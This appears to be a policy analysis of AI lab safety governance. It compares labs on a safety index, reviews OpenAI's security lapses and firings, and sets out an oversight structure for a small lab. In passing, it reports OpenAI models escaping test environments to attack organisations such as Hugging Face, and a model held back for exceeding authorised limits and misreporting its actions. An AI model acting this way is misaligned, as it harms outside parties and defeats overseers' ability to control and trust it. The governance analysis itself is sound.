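| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | China | No | Fewer than 200 (early 2025, press reports) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | France | No | More than 250 (2025, press reports) |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

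DeepSeek and Mistral, the two smallest companies, scored lowest, and Z.ai, the next smallest, came fifth. Three companies can take three of the nine places in 84 combinations, and only four are as bad as this one or worse. If size made no difference, the small companies would do at least this badly about 5% of the time. That is some evidence that small labs do worse, but there are only three of them here, and they also differ from the rest in other ways.

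Being large does not ensure strong oversight. xAI had thousands of employees and scored 0.65. Alibaba has more than 100 times as many employees as Z.ai and answers to the same national regulators, yet their scores are almost identical.

Meta and Alibaba are weaker counter-examples than their size suggests, because most of their employees sell advertising, run online shops or do other work unrelated to training models. The employee totals in their annual reports don't separate out the AI units. If Alibaba's AI unit has only a few hundred people, it belongs with the small labs, and its low score fits the pattern.

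The number of people working on safety at each company would be more useful, but only Z.ai gave the institute a figure, "10+" technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size. xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and a year later the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### Other explanations for the pattern

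Whether a company answered the survey matches the ranking even better than size does. The five companies that answered took the first five places, which would happen by chance one time in 126. Their grades averaged 1.83, while those of the four that did not answer averaged 0.58.

Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, but that explains very little of the gap. If every indicator within a domain counted equally, this one would be a tenth of one domain out of six. Going from an F to an A+ on it would raise a company's overall score by

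4.3 ÷ (10 × 6) ≈ 0.07

The answers probably mattered more as evidence for other grades, such as those on outside testing and whistleblower protection. A company with good practices also has more reason to answer, so the link doesn't prove that not answering lowers a score by itself.

The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because reviewers considered, among other things, privacy, public incidents and benchmarks that outsiders ran on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, ahead of Meta and DeepSeek with a D- and Mistral with an F. Secrecy may therefore account for much of the low scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but DeepSeek and Mistral did badly even on current harms, where disclosure matters less.

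Home country also explains part of the pattern. None of the three Chinese companies scored above 0.88. Chinese developers tend to follow binding rules and government standards and to publish few of the voluntary commitments that raise scores on the index. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this. But American-owned companies ranged from 0.65 to 2.66, and Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

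The choice of companies may also exaggerate the effect of size. The institute mostly picked developers of the most capable models, but it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company's models were not in the top ten at the time. A company with weaker models has less reason to test them for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, so the smallest labs may have scored badly partly because their models were weaker.

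The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. At least one reviewer shares its alarm. In comments the institute published with the results, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks, so the company was always likely to fail on existential safety.

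Leaving out that domain and averaging the other five letter grades raises every company's result, but the only change in the order is that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which were almost tied, swap places. The institute's views probably lower the grades without determining which company comes last.

On this evidence, small labs tend to have weaker oversight than large ones, or at least less oversight that outsiders can see. But oversight at several far larger companies is nearly as weak, so something besides headcount must matter a lot.

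### Warnings inside OpenAI

The reviewers graded OpenAI just before its most serious known safety failure. In the summer of 2026, its models broke out of their testing environments and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

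Independent researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed ChatGPT users' conversations. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times' article, reports that OpenAI at first disregarded the researchers too. OpenAI replied that it does its best to maintain safety and takes reports and concerns seriously, according to 이's *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?* (2026).

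Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, and the emails may not be the whole exchange. But OpenAI evidently had enough people to spot the problem months in advance. It also had a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who made many daily security decisions with the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic, which are also large labs, have disclosed similar escapes, according to the same article.

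Complaints about security at OpenAI go back to its days as a small lab. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the company had only a few hundred employees. Some left meetings with leaders and the board convinced that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The complaints have continued even though OpenAI has since hired thousands of people, so a shortage of staff might explain the early ones but not the later ones.

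Growth increased one security risk at OpenAI. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Each new engineer was another person who could leak those details or have an account stolen. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its models' weights.

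In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one of AsiaOne's sources said. OpenAI presents its recent actions as proof that its security programme identifies risks and responds decisively. The transfer also suggests that OpenAI already had the engineers it needed but had assigned them to other work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

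Large labs also face financial pressure to release models quickly. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those prices. A large lab has more people to check a model than a small lab does, but it can also lose far more money by delaying the launch.

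### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models step by step, watching for problems and strengthening safeguards in response. It argues that no laboratory test can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. The approach has worked at least once. In its survey answers to the institute, OpenAI cites a 2025 update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company then restored the previous version.

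David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning, he argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that the company was no longer careful enough. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, quotes his claim that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable.

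Both sides can be right about different faults. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not undo a break-in at another company. Releasing the models gradually to the public would not have helped, because they escaped during testing. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished examining its latest flagship only after its own staff were using the model widely, which is too late if a model can do damage from inside the company.

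Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The aim is that no single human mistake can lead to disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

The mathematics of redundancy is attractive. Suppose that three separate checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

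0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But suppose that before one launch in twenty, managers are in such a hurry that all three checks let everything through. The chance of missing a fault is then

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

which is about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth check would lower it only to about 0.050. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they try to prevent it by making sure that one event can't disable every safeguard at once. In an AI lab, a launch date can be such an event. Hiring more reviewers helps little if they all report to the person who set the date.

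Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison. Engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades and know many of the faults they must guard against, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

OpenAI answered Robinson that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the planned October launch in the last days of September after internal tests raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

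The cancellation is good evidence that safety review at OpenAI can stop a product. OpenAI launched three other models that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so it was hardly being cautious about releases in general. However, the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn worldwide attention when OpenAI cancelled the launch, and there is no sign that its leaders wanted to go ahead. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risky models. Nobody outside the company knows whether the group could stop a launch that those leaders were determined to make.

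### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three researchers who worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts, all from posts on X:

- Mikita Balesni had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets.
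- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

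All three researchers say these reasons were pretexts. OpenAI says each of them broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

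Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing OpenAI's records. Secrecy rules are legitimate, and a safety researcher can break them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage colleagues from talking to evaluators, particularly if OpenAI did not explain those grounds to the people it fired. If Wang's account is accurate, there was also a basic failure of access control at a company with thousands of employees.

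As in Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, the people who raised concerns worked for the company whose products they were checking, and it could fire them.

### When to add people and when to add power

A lab can often tell which it needs by asking whether anybody had noticed the fault before it did harm.

If nobody at the lab had checked for a problem, the lab needs more people or different skills. DeepSeek's exposed database and untranslated privacy notice probably went unchecked in this way. Reports from outside researchers also take staff time, because somebody has to read each one, reproduce the bug and fix it.

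More staff would have helped less where employees had already warned of the problem. Two employees told OpenAI's executives that tests were poorly monitored, and staff at X reportedly warned managers repeatedly that AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Each company needed someone who could delay the test or product until it was safer, even if the executives responsible for the launch objected.

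The index's reviewers found that the power to halt a release independently of executives was unclear or missing at several of the largest companies. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind held it. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and xAI has not defined who makes them.

Some faults call for neither remedy. OpenAI could have narrowed access to its shared code without hiring anybody or giving anyone a veto.

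Large labs have an advantage in the first case. OpenAI could move a quarter of its production engineers to security at short notice, while a lab with eight engineers could move only two. But the small lab can give an existing employee the power to stop a release as easily as OpenAI can, provided its founder agrees to be overruled.

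## A workable oversight structure for a 30-person lab

A founder who agrees to let someone else stop a release still has to choose that person and make sure they hear about faults before launch. This section illustrates a structure for an invented lab, and no real company is known to use all of it. The lab has 30 staff and sells a chatbot made by modifying a downloadable model. It changes the product 12 times a week and has two major releases a year.

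The structure has seven parts, and the hours are rough estimates:

| Part | Staff hours a week | What the time goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who can stop a release | 5 | Reading test results, deciding on releases, reporting to the board every quarter |
| Sorting changes by risk | 9 | Five minutes per change, plus a day a week to keep the automatic tests current |
| Second approver, who reviews every risky change | 16 | Four changes at four hours each |
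| Register of data sources and access | 2 | Adding new sources and removing old permissions |
| Incident log | 1 | Writing up faults |
| Reporting channel outside the chain of command | Under 1 | About ten hours a year |
| Outside test before major releases | 2 | Fifty hours per release, plus the tester's fee |

The total is about 35 hours a week, or 3% of the 1,200 hours that 30 people work. That is slightly less than one full-time job, but several people have to share it because nobody may approve their own work. Building the tests and the register would take an engineer perhaps another month or two at the start.

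### Sorting changes by risk

One reviewer who can clear 10 changes a week could not keep up with all 12, so the lab sends eight of them to automatic tests. With four left for the reviewer, the average time to approval is

1/(10 − 4) = 1/6 of a week

or a little less than one working day. But sorting takes out the easy changes, so the remaining four may well need longer than average. If they take eight hours each instead of four, the reviewer can clear only five a week, and the average becomes

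1/(5 − 4) = 1 week

Doubling the length of each review makes the wait six times as long. It also increases the time spent on the whole structure to about 51 hours a week, or 4% of the lab's total.

The slower queue also takes longer to recover from interruptions. If the reviewer takes two weeks' holiday, eight changes will be waiting. A reviewer who can clear ten a week catches up in about nine days. One who can clear five reduces the backlog by only one change a week, so catching up takes eight weeks. The lab therefore needs a trained deputy.

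Joshi and colleagues found that most governance frameworks sort risks into broad categories but give little specific guidance on managing them. The lab needs a rule that an engineer can apply in five minutes. It could count a change as risky if it affects any of these:

- the system prompt, or the code that assembles it
- the model's weights or the safety filters around the model
- the user data that the lab keeps or shares
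- what the chatbot is able to do, such as editing photographs

*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025), written for small medical AI firms, lets work that affects only people inside the company go ahead without extra scrutiny. That may be sensible for a medical firm's internal tools, but it is less safe for a lab that trains capable models, since OpenAI's models attacked other organisations while OpenAI was still testing them. The framework also treats any change to a live model, however minor, as a new version that must go through the original tests again. This rule suits AI labs better, and automatic tests make it practical.

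The lab can sort a change wrongly by sending a harmless one to the reviewer or by treating a risky one as routine. The first mistake wastes the reviewer's time, and at the slower speed the reviewer has hardly any to spare. One such mistake a week would bring arrivals up to five, equal to the reviewer's capacity, and the average wait would keep growing. Engineers tired of waiting would then be tempted to call their changes routine.

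Sending a risky change to the automatic tests is more dangerous. If this happened to one in 20 of the lab's roughly 208 risky changes a year, about ten would skip the reviewer. Most would do no harm, but the mistake is hard to notice because it shortens the queue, which looks like an improvement. At the slower speed, the average wait would fall from seven days to about six.

According to xAI, a code update restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025. An engineer could easily have misclassified that update, in good faith, as an ordinary software change. Software can catch this kind of mistake by assembling the complete system prompt before and after every change and sending any difference to the reviewer. It can also check which files a change touches, which makes it harder to pass off a risky change as routine or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

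The reviewer can also pick one of the eight routine changes at random each week and spend 15 minutes checking its label. If ten risky changes a year end up in the wrong group, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A year of spot checks would probably reveal that the sorting rule misclassifies some changes, but each mistake would have only a one in eight chance of being checked.

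### The officer and the second approver

The officer is there for cases like OpenAI's poorly monitored tests, when executives go ahead despite warnings from staff. Like Anthropic's responsible officer, this person reports to the board every quarter. The officer should not be in charge of the product or its launch date. In a lab of 30, the head of security or an experienced engineer from another team could do the job.

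Only the board can overrule or dismiss the officer, and it has to record its reasons. To make this easier for a founder to accept, a hold could lapse after five working days unless an outside director confirms it, which would limit the delay an overcautious officer could cause.

Nemteanu and colleagues instead hold a formal meeting where everyone involved reviews a report on the model, and they give the final go/no-go decision to leaders who weigh the model's risks against the needs of the business. This makes it clear who is responsible but leaves the choice with the people who probably most want to launch.

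A founder could bypass the officer by calling a launch a "preview" or a "beta", so the lab should define a release as any access by people outside the company. A founder who controls the board could also have it dismiss the officer, and no internal rule can reliably prevent that. Even without pressure from above, the officer may hesitate to delay a release, because startup staff usually own shares and a delay could cost them money.

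The second approver guards against a simpler failure, unapproved edits like those xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in February and May 2025. In the invented lab, software blocks every change to the system prompt or the weights until the reviewer or the deputy approves it. The same rule applies to copying the weights out of the lab's systems or publishing them, because nobody can undo either. Staff may restore the last approved version without asking, so the rule doesn't delay repairs.

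The easiest way to evade this check is to approve changes without reading them. The officer can test for this by planting a fault in one change a month and removing the fault before the change goes live. If the reviewer catches nine of the twelve faults in a year, the check is working reasonably well, but catching only two would mean approval is a formality. The software should also report every override by an administrator to the officer, and administrators should not be able to turn those reports off.

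### Records of data and incidents

The register has one line for each dataset, recording where the data came from, the legal basis for using it, where the lab stores it, who can open it, which other companies receive it and when the lab will delete it. DeepSeek would have had trouble filling one in without noticing its undisclosed transfers and missing legal bases. The register also helps with permissions that are no longer needed, like the email access that Jasmine Wang described at OpenAI.

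Two hours a week is enough only if staff don't have to repeat work. Nemteanu and colleagues suggest that one documented legal review can cover repeated use of the same data. The lab can also use the register to help write the public summary of training content that EU law requires.

Staff can accidentally make the register incomplete by copying data to a laptop or a forgotten storage account. Every week, software should compare the register with the data in the lab's storage and the permissions people hold. It should also scan the lab's internet addresses for open databases like the one Wiz found at DeepSeek. If each permission expires after 90 days unless somebody renews it, anyone whose renewal is forgotten will lose access and soon complain.

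In the incident log, staff record each fault that reached users, when it began, who noticed it, how they fixed it and which check should have caught it. A lab can repeat its mistakes, as xAI seems to have done, or lose knowledge when people leave, and the log helps guard against both. It also helps the lab judge the other parts of the structure; for example, if users find most of the faults before staff do, the tests are too weak.

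People can keep incidents out of the log by calling them bugs, and they are more likely to do this if managers use the log to assign blame. The software should open an entry whenever someone reverses a change or overrides an approval, so that an engineer has to explain the event but doesn't have to decide whether it counts as an incident. An hour a week is enough for one or two short entries. A serious incident would take far longer, but the lab would have to spend that time anyway.

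### The reporting channel and the outside test

A reporting channel is for people who would otherwise have to complain to the manager they hold responsible, as Devin Kim describes at xAI. In the hypothetical lab, the channel is an outside director or a lawyer hired by the board, who can put a matter on the board's agenda. Ten hours a year covers a short staff briefing and perhaps one or two reports.

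The channel is weaker in a small company because anonymity hardly works there. If only three people knew about a fault, the founder has a one in three chance of guessing who reported it. The director can disguise the source by asking about several subjects at once, or by waiting for the next routine check if the danger is not urgent. Employment contracts could also help by letting a person's shares continue to vest while the board investigates a report, since this would weaken one of the motives Kim alleges for his dismissal.

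An outside test covers what the lab's own people haven't thought of. It has to happen before the release, whereas Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's model afterwards. Staff would spend about 50 hours giving the testers access, answering their questions and fixing what they find.

A lab can evade the test by calling a release minor or by giving the testers a safer version than the one it plans to launch. The lab should therefore define major releases in advance, for example as any new base model, publication of weights, or new ability that involves images of people or actions on other computers. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the model the testers examined, so that the officer can check whether the released model is the same one.

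The lab can also ignore the results. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list of missing tools includes a duty to fix deficiencies and ways to tell the right people outside the company about failed checks. A small lab can supply a modest version of both by having the testers send their report to the officer and the board on the same day they send it to the founder.

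### Help that small labs can get now

Labs have already tried having outsiders test individual models, and developers share a good deal of safety software. Most other outside help for a small lab has been designed or planned but is not yet available.

Shared software is useful because a lab that builds on a downloadable model often has to add its own safeguards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners. According to the paper, most models that companies run on their own servers come with some built-in filters for harmful content, but developers who use open models have to choose and connect separate tools. Many of these tools duplicate one another or don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. The group also found few tests for languages other than English and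 limited defences against planted instructions. A 30-person lab can therefore borrow only part of its automatic testing.

The SAFE-AI framework is the only one of these schemes designed with a small AI company. Medical Timeseries Networks worked on it with ethics researchers, a consultant and a university professor for 20 weeks in 2025. They began with a two-hour workshop for the company's data science team and then met for an hour a week. The company sent one executive to the weekly meetings, so they took about 20 hours of its time, not counting any work in between. That is very little, but the other five participants came from outside the company, and most small labs would have to find such helpers and perhaps pay them.

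Nobody has yet reported whether the framework works. Nemteanu and colleagues planned to try it on a patient-monitoring product and a data project, counting the hours each phase took and surveying the staff who used it, but their paper contains no results. One author is affiliated with the company. Their work is decent evidence that a small firm can design a review process cheaply, but it doesn't yet show that the process catches faults.

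A small lab can't simply hire the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as an auditor. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit on 15 January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank and writes, "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly". At launch, it had only plans for pilot audits. It had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough to pay 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a machine-written summary of Fortune's story.

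A small lab can make more immediate use of AVERI's thinking about what an audit should cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper connected with the launch, sets out four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for the most advanced AI. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information and check the developer's claims against it. They would look at information security, how the company makes safety decisions, and models that only its own staff use. In a *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage also argued for auditing whole organisations instead of single models.

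An auditor of the 30-person lab would want the register, the incident log and the record of approvals. If the lab keeps these from the start, a later audit will cost less. Deciding who pays for the audit is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors. Delve's clients bought their SOC 2 reports this way. AVERI itself accepts free use of AI models from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

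### Help that is still a proposal

Several small labs could share one ethics board, which would cost each lab less and depend less on any one founder. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose that companies and other organisations adopt a common ethical charter, with an independent body to audit them and simpler "lite" modules for startups. They cite earlier work that calls for ethics boards with a real veto. One of their targets is for every high-impact project to pass an ethics review before launch. They concede that they have no direct pilot data, and they outline a 6-to-12-month trial.

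If a shared board met once a month, it would be too slow to handle four changes a week, because each change would wait about two weeks on average for a meeting. It could reasonably decide on major releases and hear disputes between the officer and the founder. But its members would learn the unreleased plans of competing labs, which would expose those labs to the same risk that Mercor's customers ran.

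*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when users misused their models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

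Ball wrote the scheme for developers of the most advanced models, so a small lab might not qualify. The protection also would not cover consumer protection law, which Virginia and Oregon are using against xAI. Competition between certifiers could lower standards, because a company may prefer the one that asks the fewest questions, as Delve's critics say happened with SOC 2. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, but they depend on officials noticing when a certifier has become too lenient, and a certificate can look convincing for years.

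An insurer that pays for a lab's mistakes has a reason to demand good safeguards. According to TBPN Digest, Brundage expects insurers to create demand for audits. AllMind AI reports that the AI Underwriting Company is among AVERI's donors. There is little public evidence so far that insurers' standards have changed how small labs release models.

The premium discount may also be too small to cover the cost of the structure. Suppose the 30-person lab has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, so its insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. If the structure halved that chance, the insurer could take about $50,000 off the premium. But the structure takes nearly one full-time job's worth of work, and if a specialist costs $300,000 a year, the discount would cover only a sixth of that. Larger or more likely claims could justify a larger discount, but an insurer normally pays only up to the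 policy's limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would cost far more.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to set standards for the most advanced AI models. It would cover both open-weight and closed models from any country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He based the proposal on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases, while OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum.

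OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Stan adds that nobody has set out how the body would enforce its rules.

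The planned work of the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up includes support for outside tests before release, rules for reporting incidents and qualifications for auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The companies had not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the organization could become a barrier to competitors. A 30-person lab would probably be left out of the first round too, but it could still copy the organization's incident form and hire an auditor the organization had approved. The lab would lose out if customers began to require a seal of approval that only large labs could get.

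### What leads startups to adopt costly measures

A founder can copy the whole structure from a template and then ignore it, so it matters what makes small companies act on their principles when doing so requires a sacrifice. The best-known evidence is a survey of AI startups reported in *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), which drew 225 responses between January and March 2021. The survey predates ChatGPT and is dated, but the companies had 36 employees on average, close to the size of the hypothetical lab, although almost half had fewer than 11.

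Of the startups in the main analysis, 58% had written ethical principles for AI. Because of their principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of the companies with principles had done at least one of these things. About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of the rest.

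Outside relationships predicted whether startups took costly steps better than earlier funding did. Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. Startups with GDPR experience were 18 points more likely to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues found only limited support for a link between earlier funding and these steps.

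These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A technology company may prefer partners that already have principles, as Bessen and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of GDPR experience counted startups that had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the law. Companies that had already made changes for one kind of compliance may have been readier to make them for another. Only 6% of the startups the researchers contacted replied, and founders who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply. The researchers corrected for differences in age and location but could not correct for how much the founders cared about ethics.

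*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a similar result for written principles from a later round of the survey, which had 376 responses, or 8% of the startups contacted. Of these companies, 59% had principles. Having a policy was not associated with raising more money afterwards, but costly actions such as dropping data or turning down business were. This suggests that investors may be able to distinguish startups that act on their principles from those that only write them down. Another possible explanation is that promising startups found it easier both to refuse a customer and to raise money.

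*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) found that public benefit corporations, the legal form that Anthropic uses, raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies, partly because some investors wanted social benefits as well as profit. But investment fell after American states adopted policies against investing on social or environmental grounds, so a lab can't count on this support to last. The study covers companies of all kinds and doesn't measure whether those that raised the money behaved better.

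A lab that gives oversight duties to whichever engineer has time can't assume that the engineer knows how to do them. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in AI development from 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethical principles and with ways to reduce risk varied by role and region.

If partners and customers do influence startups, the 30-person lab could use that influence to protect its officer from a founder who controls the board. A large customer's contract could require the lab to tell the customer within a week if the board overrules or dismisses the officer, and could then let the customer leave without penalty. The founder could still go ahead with the release, but might lose the customer.
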